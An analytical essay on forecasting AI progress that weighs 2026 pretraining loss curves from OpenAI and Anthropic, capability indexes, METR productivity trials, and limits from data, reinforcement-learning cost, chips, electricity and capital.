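In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large amount of data. He wants AI companies to adopt loss as a common measure of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his counterpart at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan (2026), explains that companies would also promise not to go below certain levels of loss until they understand and monitor their models better.

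Pachocki's post of 22 November 2026 gives the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all of them on the same sample of its own code, which it had held out of training. Using private code is good in one respect, because it is unlikely to have reached the training data through the public internet.

The losses in the table below are measured in log-perplexity. As Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raising e to that average gives the perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. The first two losses come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese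 technology press.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

These losses are far below the 1.8 to 2.5 that the Chinchilla formula gives, but the models haven't necessarily gone below the formula's minimum loss. That minimum depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, and code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

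In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by 2 percent a year in the first period and 14 percent a year in the second. The ratio between the two rates is uncertain, and 机器之心 reports METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

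For most of the slow period, the loss fell even more slowly than the average suggests. It fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. After that, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the main exception. After this long flat stretch, the loss fell steeply.

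Raschka thinks the chart confirms what he had been saying in 2025, that pretraining is not plateauing. He is right about 2026, but the figures for the two years before that look much more like a plateau. They match what employees told reporters in late 2024, that larger pretraining runs were disappointing. The plateau turned out to be temporary, but nobody could have known that from the leaks or the loss figures up to that point.

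### Why the loss started falling faster

Some of the change could come from how it was measured. Thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits it used little held-out data. Thezvi doubts that this explains the result but doesn't rule it out.

Another possible source of error is that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and it isn't clear that the chart corrects for this. If the new tokens each covered 3 percent more text, a model of unchanged ability would have a loss about 0.027 higher, which is more than a year's progress at the old rate. The change in tokens could have hidden some improvement in 2024, but it can't explain a break in 2026.

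Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, so they would improve faster on a test made of code than on language in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this. He measured the losses of 19 models that anyone can download on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and his main result was about the same whichever he used. This weakens the objection, although OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more than the developers of those 19 models did.

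If the acceleration is real, the simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a new model called Spud as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI solved its training problems, applied the accumulated improvements and then, with a working method, used computing capacity that was already available. Gw doesn't insist that this is true but calls it the hypothesis to beat, and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

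Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published on 4 December, support this account. According to 机器之心, Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023 and Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026, a fall of about 0.020 a year. Anthropic's best unreleased model reached 0.225 in November, so the loss has fallen by about 0.043 a year since April. The rate has therefore roughly doubled at most, although 机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. The change is smaller still if we count only released models, as METR did for OpenAI. If a discovery or tool available to everyone had caused OpenAI's sevenfold change, the fall in Anthropic's loss should have sped up more than this.

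Better training data may also have contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the best publicly known model design and the best public collection of text from various years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they reduced it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, and they think careful data selection matters less for big models, which have room to learn from almost anything.

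Some people credit AI itself, because coding agents now do much of the research work at these companies. This explanation has very different implications from gw's. A company can use up a two-year backlog only once, whereas research that AI accelerates might keep getting faster. Several kinds of data would help to separate the explanations:

- **Training compute for each model.** Raschka asks for the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. If the steep stretch lies on the same line as the old models, OpenAI simply started training larger ones.
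- **Losses per character on several kinds of text.** These would remove the effects of new tokens and of extra code in training.
- **Losses of models that OpenAI trained in 2024 and 2025 but never released.** A steady fall among them would mean that the sudden break came from the release schedule.

### The same loss, different ability

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve mainly to argue that loss is a poor basis for a limit on AI development. 机器之心's article gives losses and scores for models from both companies. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

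| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Only the shapes of the Claude and OpenAI loss curves are comparable. Claude's losses look three times better, but each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The index scores aren't strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

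Comparing GPT-4o, o1 and o3 comes close to a controlled experiment. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on the same pretrained model, which would explain why their losses are almost identical. Yet the index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, almost entirely because of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The loss doesn't reflect either of these, because OpenAI measures it before reinforcement learning begins and a chain of thought doesn't lower it. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less on the index.

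The index also rose more slowly in the period when pretraining improved most. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, while loss did not change, and about 27 points in the 19 months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, while loss fell by 0.141. 机器之心 reports that METR also noticed that the rise in the index did not speed up nearly as much in 2026 as the fall in loss did.

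Epoch AI's version of the index went from 147 for o3 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, again with little change in pretraining. A forecaster who had followed only the loss from 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI was making almost no progress and missed the arrival of reasoning models.

The two companies also sped up at different times. A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's long-running thread, notes that OpenAI's trend on the index became about twice as steep in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. The author suspects that both changes reflect the start of large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, each company doubled its speed once, from the same cause, and combining the two doublings into a fourfold acceleration would be a mistake.

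Loss still helps predict scores. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's index score from its loss and release date, and it accounted for 90 percent of the variation among his 19 models. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. So roughly half of their progress (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent) would have happened without any improvement in pretraining. Kaplan concludes that loss usually gives "a lower bound on model capabilities" but no upper bound.

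If companies adopt Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss, developers will have a reason to make their loss figures look worse, since customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan lists ways to do this without harming the finished product, such as changing how training winds down. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can still be arbitrarily capable. Loss figures from before any such limit will therefore be more trustworthy than later ones.

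The end of the plateau mildly supports the returns claim, since developers now have two working routes to better models. But METR's horizon of 27 hours already reflects models from the steep part of the curve, so the trend already includes most of this evidence. A likelihood ratio of about 1.3 seems fair, which moves a forecaster from 75 to 80 percent. For the sufficiency claim, the ratio is close to 1, as it was for GPT-4's loss, because both sides expected better prediction.

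### How far a loss curve can be extended

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is still the best case for extrapolating loss. It worked because almost everything except size stayed the same: the training method, the kind of data, the tokens and the test. In the chart from November 2026, only the test stayed the same. The chart plots loss against time, and over that time OpenAI changed its methods, data and budget together. The line through it summarizes one company's recent history, and there is much less reason to treat it as a law.

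Compute also explains less of the recent progress than many outsiders assumed. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable in the world. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The size of the largest run is therefore becoming a worse proxy for ability, and the inputs claim could turn out false even if models keep improving.

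Even with a fixed method, a forecaster would need to know the test text's irreducible loss, the floor below which loss cannot fall. Suppose each hundredfold increase in effective compute removes 56 percent of the loss above that floor, as in the corrected Chinchilla formula. The released figures for OpenAI's code fit a floor of either 0.5 or 0.7. If the floor is 0.5, the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra equals a 12-fold increase in effective compute. If it is 0.7, the improvement equals a nearly 900-fold increase, and very little further progress is possible.

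OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically gives the right token a probability of about one half. If log-perplexity keeps falling by 0.156 a year, as on the steep line, a released model would reach 0.70 around April 2027. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, that would take until the second half of 2029. If gw is right about the backlog, the date should fall between the two. The models released next summer will therefore be good evidence about which explanation is correct.

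What such a model could do is a separate question. OpenAI reports that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and gw guesses that a model with this pretraining solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. But the mathematics label was added to the chart after the result. Thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The chart's label at 0.70, "further transformative capabilities", isn't much of a prediction either, because it doesn't name any specific capabilities.

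A smooth fall in loss doesn't translate into a smooth rise in ability, for two reasons. The first is that loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the correct token, whereas getting a multiple-choice question right also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers. If the probability of the correct option rises from 30 to 35 percent while that of a wrong one rises from 32 to 40, the loss falls but the model still chooses the wrong answer.

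The second reason is that small errors compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and mistakes can't be corrected, a model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time completes the task 5 percent of the time. At 99 percent it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Most words in ordinary text have long been easy for models to predict, so the improvement that makes long tasks feasible may barely change the average loss.

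A forecast that predicts loss from compute and then task success from loss is subject to the errors of both steps. Extrapolating task scores directly is usually safer, provided the scores measure real ability.

### What a test score measures

A score stops being informative as it nears 100 percent. In the statistical model that Epoch AI used for its index of mathematics tests, each AI system has an ability and each question has a difficulty. On a typical question, one unit of extra ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. That raises a system from 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises a system at 95 percent only to 98. Equal gains in ability therefore add less and less to a high score, and a chart of raw scores will level off whether or not progress has slowed. Test makers respond by writing harder tests, but AI systems soon score near the maximum on those too. METR's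 *Progress Report* (2026), covering the three months to February, described even the newly enlarged set of time-horizon tasks as nearly saturated.

Indexes such as Epoch AI's avoid this by combining easy and hard tests, but their units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale of its mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. A score has no fixed relation to how much work a model can do, and nobody can say whether going from 150 to 170 is as large a gain in ability as going from 130 to 150.

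Claims of gradual acceleration are therefore fragile, because stretching the scale can turn a curve into a straight line. Claims of a sudden break are more robust, because a slope that doubles from one month to the next will still double after any smooth change of scale. Loss bent sharply in February 2026, and no smooth rescaling can give the capability index a matching bend then, so the mismatch between the two is hard to dismiss as a matter of units.

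Contamination is a different problem, in which a model's training data includes the test questions or very similar text. Gemini Ultra's eight-point gain on HellaSwag shows how sensitive scores can be to such text. Even without leakage, models do better on familiar material. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) cites earlier findings that accuracy is higher when a test's vocabulary is more common in the training text. A high score on common topics still reflects knowledge, but it is weak evidence that the model will do well on questions about a company's internal procedures or an unusual piece of equipment.

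Developers also choose what to improve. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which progress accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. This hardly matters for the returns claim, since METR's time horizon is one of the three measures. But a forecaster should discount the acceleration heavily when judging the sufficiency claim, because that claim covers every occupation done at a computer.

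Even within programming, a model that passes the test may not be able to do the job. SWE-bench accepts a repair if the software then passes a set of automatic tests. But according to the title of a March 2026 note linked from METR's *Progress Report*, many of these passing solutions would not be merged into the actual software. A working programmer also has to write code that colleagues can read and maintain. Success on SWE-bench is therefore weaker evidence of real ability than Patel's Skeptic expected when he chose the test.

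### From scores to working time

The most careful attempt to measure how useful AI is in real work is a randomised trial by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, averaging about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

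The programmers' tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted reductions of 39 and 38 percent, respectively.

The slowdown in the trial is consistent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about an hour on METR's own tasks, because those tasks are self-contained. The programmers in the trial worked on projects they already knew intimately, which had over a million lines of code on average and very strict standards. Someone who read the horizon chart without considering this difference would have expected the model to help considerably. Earlier experiments with simpler, artificial tasks had found that AI saved a good deal of time. Becker and colleagues examined 21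 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They stress that AI might still help other programmers, or the same ones later.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new recruits, it estimates 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero.

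The trial probably underestimates the benefit, because AI had become too popular to study this way. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so the time they spent on any one task was hard to define.

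METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement. Its *Progress Report* makes the stronger claim that recent models cause material acceleration. The refusals are some evidence that the tools help, since people rarely turn down paid work to keep a tool that slows them down. But the participants in the first trial also thought that AI was helping them, and they were wrong by 39 percentage points. AI tools probably did become useful to expert programmers during 2025, but no estimate of how useful is reliable.

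The same caution applies to productivity figures from AI companies, which often rest on staff surveys or counts of code changes. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that such counts measure the volume of output, which can rise without any gain in productivity. It also describes data that the software firm Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were producing more, but the time their colleagues spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output.

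All this is modest evidence against the sufficiency claim. Even if today's methods lead to systems that match professionals by 2035, we would still expect a period in which AI produces plausible work that people must check and repair. Slow reviews and a trial of early-2025 tools are nearly as likely in that future as in one where the methods fall short, so a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 against the claim is enough. The ratio would grow if models with time horizons of several weeks still saved experts little time on real projects. Researchers will need a new kind of trial to find that out, perhaps with fixed tasks or short, better-paid sessions, both of which METR is considering.

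## Arguments that data, power or money will run out

A coming shortage of something AI progress depends on might show where the ceiling is, which a fitted curve can't do. It would give a forecaster a reason to expect a slowdown and a rough date for it. The best-known recent argument of this kind comes from AI100, a Stanford University study in which a panel of experts assesses AI every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists 12 takeaways from the panel's November 2026 report, the first of which is that scaling is running into "data and compute constraints".

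Arguments like this have a common form:

1. Progress at the present pace needs some input, such as text or electricity, to grow at a certain rate.
2. After a certain date, the supply can't grow that fast.
3. Nothing else can take the input's place.
4. Progress will therefore slow by about that date.

People on both sides can often agree on how fast an input such as data, power or money must grow and how much of it exists, because these can be counted, but they usually disagree about whether there is a substitute for it.

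The AI100 panel finds several limits to scaling: new high-quality data is scarce, and compute for frontier models costs too much (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). It expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason to drive the next phase. If the current pace continues, it expects the next five years to surprise people as much as the last five did. By "limits to scaling" the panel means limits to feeding ever more text and compute into training. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also count as scaling under the broad definition, so the panel's conclusion is barely evidence for or against the returns claim (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

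### The missing text

In *Will scaling work?*, Patel's Skeptic starts from an estimate that a model would need 10³⁵ training operations to write a scientific paper that passes for a human's. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that training would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens. Skeptic says this is five orders of magnitude more text than developers seem to have, and he expects high-quality text to run out in 2024. He worries that people will hear "five orders of magnitude" as "five times" and expect a few doublings in efficiency to close a 100,000-fold gap.

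His figures imply a supply of only about 6 trillion tokens. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repeated use. Their estimate alone cuts the shortfall from 100,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

Skeptic's estimate of the compute needed, 10³⁵ operations, was much further off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations (published by Our World in Data). This is eight orders of magnitude below Skeptic's estimate, yet OpenAI's models of this generation have produced groundbreaking mathematics, which is harder than writing a paper that sounds human. Skeptic extended the scaling curves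 for pretraining, which left out what reinforcement learning could add.

Skeptic gave three reasons to doubt reinforcement learning. A program that plays Go gets a clear signal when it wins, but original reasoning has no such signal. Searching through possible thoughts would also take far more compute than searching through Go moves. Finally, nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could increase a model's underlying abilities instead of just bringing out what was already there. Believer replied that a model only has to succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, rewarding that attempt can raise the rate to ten in a hundred, then ninety, and then the model can start on harder problems.

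Events have mostly favoured Believer in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Skeptic's first objection still has force elsewhere. Bouchard (2025) points out in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* that privacy also keeps some kinds of data scarce. Hardly any recordings exist of psychotherapy sessions or closed-door business negotiations. More web pages wouldn't fill these gaps, and a computer can't easily grade a therapist's work. Because the sufficiency claim covers all computer-based occupations, these gaps are a better argument against it than the total amount of text.

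Synthetic text, which models write for other models to learn from, has so far been a partial substitute for real text. besthub.dev's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of another Stanford survey, says purely synthetic data can't yet replace real data in pretraining, but mixing the two can make training 5 to 10 times faster. Synthetic data works best for small models and for narrow uses such as generating code. The summary also reports that developers get more out of existing text by removing duplicates and choosing better samples, and that a data shortage isn't imminent.

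The stock of public text could still become a constraint within a few years. A training run that used all 300 trillion tokens at 20 per parameter would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, or 29 times GPT-6 Astra's compute. The largest runs would reach that size in late 2028 if they grow fivefold a year, or in mid-2030 if they grow 2.5-fold. Both dates are well inside Villalobos and colleagues' range. A pretraining run of 10²⁹ operations, the threshold in the inputs claim, would need almost twice the stock. So a developer that wants to reach 10²⁹ will probably have to spend much of the compute on reinforcement learning, synthetic text or something other than text, all of which the inputs claim allows.

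### The cost of more reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may substitute for text, but the philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that developers had nearly reached the limit of how far they could scale it. His calculation in *How Well Does RL Scale?* starts from the two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show the model's AIME score rising with thinking time and with reinforcement-learning compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell that each covers about a hundredfold increase.

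A 100-fold increase in thinking time raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it from only about 33 to 66 percent. On a logarithmic axis, the line for reinforcement learning is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude, and getting from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord checked this against a later chart, on which a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning took OpenAI's models from about 26 to 88 percent.

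He then asked how much more inference or reinforcement learning compute would match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which historically took about 100 times more pretraining compute. He cited two estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so its compute would need to grow by a factor of 1,000,000.

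OpenAI could afford the early increases because it started from almost nothing. This table extends Ord's example, counting pretraining compute as 1:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Total with ten times more reinforcement learning | Increase in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

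The first row is Ord's guess at the step from o1 to o3. xAI suggested in July 2025 that its model Grok 4 had reached the third row, with as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into pretraining. Ord estimates that the industry had by then scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would also multiply the total cost by about a million. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips in one data centre. Ord calculates that the next step would require a million new data centres of that size and five years of the world's electricity.

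He concluded that developers might get one more jump from a tenfold increase. After that, they would have to rely on longer reasoning by the models, which costs money with each use.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well. But it doubts the factor of 10,000, which depends on slopes read from a few points on charts with no numbers. It also cites a study in which an improved training method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though at much smaller scales. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost.

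The result is very sensitive to the slope. If better methods doubled the slope, reinforcement learning would be as efficient as inference, and matching the gain from a GPT generation would take 1,000 times as much reinforcement learning instead of 1,000,000 times. Starting from Grok 4's even split between pre-training and reinforcement learning, that would multiply total training compute by about 500. This would still be very expensive, but if compute grew between 2.5-fold and fivefold a year, developers would reach that level in four to seven years.

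Longer thinking also gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. To score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, which is about fivefold a year. If costs keep falling 5 to 10 times a year, then in three to four years 1,000 times more thinking would cost what today's amount costs now. Epoch AI warns that the trend may make small models look better than they are, because they tend to do better on benchmarks than on real work.

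Nobody outside the laboratories has shown that the slope in Ord's essay was wrong. But he also concluded that companies may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, and that conclusion depended on his belief that pretraining had stalled. Pretraining loss fell quickly again in 2026, and by November METR's time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

Bouchard doesn't consider substitutes when arguing that AGI has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by the end of 2032. Part of the argument is that almost certainly nobody will build Ord's million data centres by then. That makes a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning by 2032 very unlikely, but it makes AGI equally unlikely only if AGI can't arrive any other way. The low number therefore depends almost entirely on Bouchard's other arguments, which are mainly about how slowly AI systems learn.

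### Chips

Compute is harder to replace than text, because reinforcement learning, synthetic data and longer reasoning all use it. Growth in the supply of chips has already slowed. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI, which published the analysis, sees signs of a further slowdown since then, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Supply can also jump. In a single quarter, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the Google-designed chips it ships, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

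The inputs claim is about the largest single training run, which can grow faster than total chip sales if one developer uses a larger share of the chips or trains for longer. To get from GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, the largest run must grow about threefold a year. These are the results of extending four different trends from GPT-6 Astra:

| Trend | Yearly growth | Largest run by the end of 2030 |
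| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5-fold | 9.5 × 10²⁹ |
| Largest data centre since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips sold each quarter since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 4.8 × 10²⁸ |
| From Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra | 1.7-fold | 9.6 × 10²⁷ |

The fivefold rate comes from Epoch AI, which also estimates that Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The second row assumes that training runs grow in line with the largest site, whose computing capacity Epoch AI estimates has doubled every seven months. The last row uses only two models and may be too low, because Epoch AI has no compute estimate for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones.

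Two of the four trends reach the threshold. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI judged that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by the end of the decade, but a company would also have to choose to do one. Anthropic, for example, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for most of its 2026 models. Companies may not do a 10²⁹ run even when they can, if they get more from using their compute for experiments, synthetic data and serving customers. A probability of about 40 percent seems fair for the inputs claim.

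### Power and capital

The world produces far more electricity than one training run needs, although electricity is often described as a hard limit. According to Ord, a training run with a million times Grok 4's compute would take five years of the world's electricity. A run of 10²⁹ operations is only 200 times Grok 4's, so on the same chips it would take about a thousandth of one year's supply, or 30 terawatt-hours. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase, so the projected growth could power such a run many times over.

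The difficulty is getting enough power to the right places in time. Using 30 terawatt-hours in six months requires a constant supply of about 7 gigawatts, while the largest site Epoch AI lists has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. More efficient chips would reduce the requirement, and a developer could link several sites. The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging to limit growth. It also says planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support. Local opposition is another obstacle, and Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. These problems are good reasons to expect delays, but they don't imply a date after which growth is impossible.

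Money does have something like a hard limit. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach $640 billion a year in 2028 and $10 trillion in 2030, about a third of the output of the American economy. That won't happen, so the growth rate must fall well before then.

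Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 finding that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once that happens, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building at the same rate. The AI100 panel says that AI "is not yet paying its way" and that its effects don't yet appear in economic statistics or companies' returns.

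On the other side, Believer estimates that developers could scale up GPT-4 10,000-fold before spending reached 1 percent of world output. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, that would be a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Believer also points out that British railway investment reached 7 percent of national output in 1847. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Such a shortage supports high prices and further construction, but it also forces companies to choose between using chips for training and using them to serve paying customers.

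### How much slower growth would matter

If growth in training compute fell by half, from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, progress would slow by less than half because better algorithms also contribute. Assuming algorithms give a threefold gain each year, effective compute now grows 15-fold a year and would grow 7.5-fold after the slowdown. In orders of magnitude, that is a drop from 1.18 a year to 0.88, so progress would be about a quarter slower.

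The next table converts this into time horizons, assuming each doubling of METR's horizon requires the same multiple of effective compute. It starts in November 2026 with a horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The algorithmic gains cover the range Bengio and colleagues give.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Doubling time if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 320 hours reached | Doubling time if compute stops growing | 320 hours reached |
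| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 5.2 months | mid-2028 | 12 months | mid-2030 |
| 3-fold | 4.8 months | spring 2028 | 8.9 months | mid-2029 |
| 6-fold | 4.5 months | spring 2028 | 6.8 months | end of 2028 |

The slowdown in chip sales would delay the 320-hour horizon by only a few months, however fast algorithms improve. Even if compute stopped growing, the delay would be 1 to 2.5 years. So anyone who predicts that a chip shortage will stop progress also has to explain why algorithms would stop improving.

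The returns claim is a forecast that counts only if the largest training run grows tenfold in two years. At 2.5-fold a year, the largest run would grow only about sixfold, and the forecast would be void. Evidence of a compute shortage should therefore raise the chance that the forecast is void, but barely change the 80 percent probability the forecaster gives the claim if the run does grow tenfold.

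The table's one weak assumption is that algorithmic gains stay constant when compute growth slows. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. On the other hand, AI systems now do some of the research.

### Can AI research make up the difference?

To offset a fall in compute growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve sixfold a year instead of threefold. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithmic progress would have to be about 60 percent faster, or about two and a half times as fast if compute stopped growing completely.

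OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, gives the best measurements of how much research AI can do. In October, working without help, the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so 46 percent is not the share of research that AI has automated. Running the agents also takes computing power, the scarce input that their research is supposed to replace. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year.

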